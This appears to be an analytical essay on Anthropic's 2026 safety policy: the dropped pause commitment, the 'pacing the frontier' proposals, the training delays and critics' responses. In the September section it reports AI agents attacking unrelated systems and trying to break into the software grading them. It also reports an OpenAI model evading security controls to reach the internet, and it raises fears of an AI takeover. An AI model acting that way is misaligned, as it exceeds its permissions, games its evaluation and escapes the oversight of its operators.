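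Anthropic's staff defended the change in different ways. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, denied that it was a U-turn and said that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Hubinger said he had only claimed that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026. Drake Thomas thought the new policy was better, but agreed that the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were, and said this "reflected pretty poor judgement". He also agreed that the policy had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

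Another commenter, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that Anthropic was treating the lack of political will for a pause as a given, when a company in its position could help create that will by telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei had been telling the public the opposite.

The critics are largely right about the promise. The policy always allowed the board to amend it, so Anthropic followed its own rules. But Anthropic had used the pause commitment to answer critics and attract staff, so it cannot fairly defend dropping the commitment by citing the amendment procedure once it became burdensome. The exception in the policy's second version does not cover the change either. It applied when a competitor had reached a dangerous threshold or was about to, and Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic could now cross one first. Even so, he and Habryka both thought it better to drop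 an unworkable promise openly than to break it later, and Habryka did not think the RSP was a good reason for Anthropic to pause.

Williams and Freund were also hostile at first but became more favourable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so for them the loss was smaller than it looked. They valued the Roadmap and the reports on internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release. Anthropic had not lowered any of its existing protections. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could have triggered huge costs or a halt, which gave the company a reason not to admit it.

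Williams and Freund still saw serious losses. They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was real, and they doubted that a worrying Risk Report would get the same reaction. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks and might now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. They also thought Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself, and that it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Finally, they argued that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation to solve it. Semafor reported that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, which makes that criticism hard to answer.

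### June: a way to slow down together, and a law with teeth

On 4 June, according to Scientific American, the company's Anthropic Institute published *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement, which would mean an AI system designing and building its own successor without human help. *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added in May. In one recurring test, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. The best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

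In another experiment, AI agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The Institute concluded that recursive self-improvement had not arrived but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for.

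It therefore wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Several leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, be able to verify that the others had stopped, and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who judges. The Institute thought this harder than controlling missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a silo and a developer that cheats could take the lead. It planned to research verification and bring governments and companies together to discuss it. Anthropic expected that, if a working system existed, it would slow down or pause when the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It still saw little use in pausing alone, because that would mostly change which developer was ahead.

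The Institute treated the lack of enforcement as a problem people could work on, whereas Amodei had given it in January as a reason to give up on a global halt. That is a real change, but the Institute did not call for a pause to begin. Fortune (2026) implied that it had, writing that the company was urging a pause across the industry.

Critics doubted that Anthropic's offer was sincere. Fortune noted that the company, by then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, told Outlook Business that Anthropic wanted people to discuss an option it did not plan to take. David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, complained that the company warned of disaster and then raced ahead anyway. OpenAI said that democratic governments should decide the pace, according to The US News' *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown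 if risks become too high*. The offer requires nothing of Anthropic until somebody builds the verification system, so the company's work on that system will be a better test of its sincerity.

The same month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for a much stronger law than SB 53. He wrote of transparency laws, chip controls and data collection, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible." He thought the evidence had since become undeniable, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

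Amodei now wanted the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would need independent tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government agency or private testers under government inspection could run the tests. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release, with protections against political favouritism. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report incidents promptly. He added that more aggressive measures might be needed, perhaps soon, if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

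This would let the government act before any harm had happened, a power that Anthropic had asked California in 2024 to give up in most cases. Amodei explained the change partly by politics and partly by a lack of knowledge at the time. He said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early rules might have missed the real dangers. The political explanation is more convincing, because in 2023, when people knew even less, he had asked the Senate for compulsory tests before release.

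The essay proposes no limit on training. A model can help build its successor inside the company before there is any release for the government to block.

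## September to December 2026: Slower development without a pause

On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under this approach, which he called pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

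Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second development was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A large group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the software that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group, behaving equally badly, could take over the entire internet. The forecast depends on abilities growing quickly while behaviour does not improve, and he wanted pacing to close that gap. He added that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so other companies should not dismiss this one as OpenAI's failure.

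### Why slow down now and not in 2023

Amodei still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. The 2023 models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The 2026 models do show the behaviour that researchers need to understand, and he thought even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

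This fits what Anthropic argued in 2023, that some safety problems appear only in large models. It is a good answer to anyone who wanted the pause for laboratory research. But the signatories also wanted time to write shared safety protocols and set up regulators, and governments could have started that work with the models that existed then. Amodei asked the Senate that year for restraints by 2025 or 2026. In the new essay, he lists time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down, and that would have been a benefit in 2023 too.

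His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside body, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. The team checks that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how models are trained. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support.
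- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. In a CBS interview the next day, Amodei suggested that the evaluators could also tell a company what pace they could keep up with, which might help set a speed limit.

He accepted that the democracies, acting alone, could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which in November he put at rarely more than six to twelve months. By his figures, using up that whole lead would give them at most one year, and he hoped for one or two. Any further delay would have to come from holding China back or reaching an agreement with it.

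### Rivals agree, governments mostly do not

Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the heads of three rival developers had backed Dario Amodei within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Such agreement had not looked possible in 2023. Berkowitz cautioned that the CEOs might not mean the same thing by "slow".

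In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

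Others opposed a slowdown. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told developers to run as fast as they could, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). President Trump resisted the calls and attacked Anthropic, as Kahn reported in *Push for AI regulation mounts* (2026). Yet the White House later published an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, recommended similar steps on evaluators, and it set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

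Amodei asked Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and also to negotiate with China over safety. Beijing dismissed his essay as a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The chip controls protect the lead that makes slower development feasible, but they also give China a reason to distrust whoever proposes a deal.

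### The October draft and the November principles

While Amodei was calling for slower development, Anthropic was showing a few congressional offices a draft federal bill that did not require developers to slow down. The draft leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said it put the June proposals into legislative language and left out some things Anthropic would eventually like to see in law. The ideas on pacing were so new that staff were still working out whether and how to turn them into policy.

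Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulating a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for, and that they will treat the bill as a starting point. Elsewhere he judged the draft not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Cimino's explanation is believable for a draft written over the summer, but less convincing as a reason for still circulating it in September, since Congress could have taken it as Anthropic's opening offer and bargained down from there.

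Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also criticised the company that month. Amodei answered him publicly, defending the race to the top by citing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. The company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese control, as Constantin reported in *I take responsibility* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), accepted that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at substantial cost, but found it deeply disappointing at other times. Amodei's examples are decent evidence that the company will give up revenue, but weaker evidence about its lobbying, because a strict law could cost it far more than one delayed product.

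On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for a federal law. Three would require developers to assess the risks of their models (which SB 53 already requires in part), submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The other two go beyond what he had asked for in June. One would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The other would regulate the overall pace of frontier development.

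Amodei also took a firmer line on preemption. In June, he had been willing to let Congress override state safety laws if it passed a federal law at least as strong as his framework. Now he wanted the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That would stop Congress from replacing stronger state laws with weak national rules, which was Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October draft.

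Amodei argued that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying the new rules should not protect them from being sued. He did not think liability was enough, and also wanted rules that apply before any harm occurs. This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic wanted California to rely mainly on deterrence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), strongly agreed with him on preemption and liability.

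### What Anthropic did without a law

By the time of the second essay, embedded evaluators were working inside Anthropic. The company had also delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 staff to safety work. The Chinese news site DoNews reported that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems.

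The company also began experimenting with a speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. During that time, staff can still use the new model for safety research and older models for capabilities research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow longer.

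Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, found the offer so small that he was nearly speechless. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He supposed, optimistically, that AI might need six more generations of Claude to become dangerously capable once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days. Under the proposed law, they would total 12 to 18 months, about the extra time Amodei says researchers need. Even that overstates the gain, because work on the next model continues during the wait.

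Anthropic took these steps while its own research was speeding up. In November it disclosed in its share sale prospectus that it had met the RSP's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can trigger. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried a similar estimate that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

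The finding triggered Version 3's security, logging and testing duties but did not require Anthropic to stop. Version 3 could still require a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead over its competitors. But Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom be able to say that it has such a lead.

### Doubts about motive

The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition was producing a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies to everyone helps whoever is ahead. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the public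 would know they were seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Anthropic has since met that challenge in part, because nobody forced it to delay its training run. How much it gave up is hard to judge from outside. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to do much damage, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could answer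 the question more reliably, because checking such commitments is part of their job.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection was to the race to the top. Amodei wrote that it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He conceded that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everybody up, and that the method still works, though less powerfully, when Anthropic is behind. Mowshowitz took this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic has less need to push the frontier forward if it can influence its rivals from second place. He also thought that even Anthropic's best practices were woefully inadequate for superintelligence, so persuading others to copy them would not justify the race.

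Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (So8res on LessWrong) argued in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that the company was not acting on what its leaders claim to believe. He was unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely, but he was confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He complained that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked him in September whether AI could kill all humans. In November, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, issued a statement condemning a race to recursive self-improvement.

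One LessWrong commenter defended Anthropic using invented odds. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds the technology first and a 60 per cent chance when somebody else does, Anthropic makes the world more dangerous by stopping alone. The reasoning is sound if those are the only two options, but Soares was asking Anthropic to use its influence to create a third, in which nobody builds the technology yet.

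### How far pacing differs from a pause

Under pacing, unlike a general pause, each developer continues to train, release and sell models. Pacing is much closer to the conditional pause that Anthropic promised in 2023. In November the company set a safety standard for its next training run, judged that it did not meet the standard, and delayed the run, as the original RSP would have required. But the original RSP defined the safeguards in advance and kept training stopped until they were ready. Amodei instead gave a planned date for resuming and two general aims, better alignment and better protection for the model's weights. Outsiders cannot tell from those aims whether Anthropic should start the run in January.

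Congress already had a much stronger proposal before it. In early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), the bill would pause advanced AI development until Congress sets federal safety rules and permanently ban superintelligence. In Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders described superintelligence as a mind that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond our control. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

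| Measure | What stops | For how long | Who must comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic, by choice |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Anthropic, by choice |
| Waiting period in Amodei's proposed law | The same | 60 to 90 days per model | Frontier developers under US law |
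| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced AI development; superintelligence | Until Congress sets rules; permanently | Developers under US law |
| The global pause Amodei accepted in December | AI development | Not specified | All countries, including China |

Anthropic does not appear to have taken a formal position on the bill. Amodei rejected its approach in the CBS interview, saying that a complete ban was the wrong direction because people would never get the medical breakthroughs and other benefits of AI. This objection to the permanent ban applies only weakly to the temporary pause, which would postpone the benefits until Congress had passed rules of the kind he wants.

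In the second essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he named no evidence that would change its mind.

Six days later, on 6 December, he wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that if there were a truly global and verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it" (quoted in International Business Times, *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development*, 2026). He said "we should try", though he thought the chances were very low, especially of keeping such a pause in place for long.

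The two statements are consistent that a pause is unlikely, but hard to reconcile on whether it would be desirable. A pause that includes China would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but it would still delay the benefits, and Amodei continued to believe that developers can build AI safely. He may have meant in the essay only that a pause by some countries, or a permanent one, would be undesirable. If so, he left out the case his critics cared about most. The later statement is close to what the Anthropic Institute had written in June, when it expected the company to join a verified halt by the other leading developers.

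Amodei thought a global slowdown was more realistic than a pause. In his account, democracies would regulate their own developers, and chip controls, better security and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs) would hold China back. He expected China to slow itself somewhat too, because its rulers see AI as a political threat. Governments would also negotiate limited agreements, for instance on incident hotlines and the worst military uses. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is pursuing a broader agreement and plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek global regulation of AI safety. Amodei has supported the effort.
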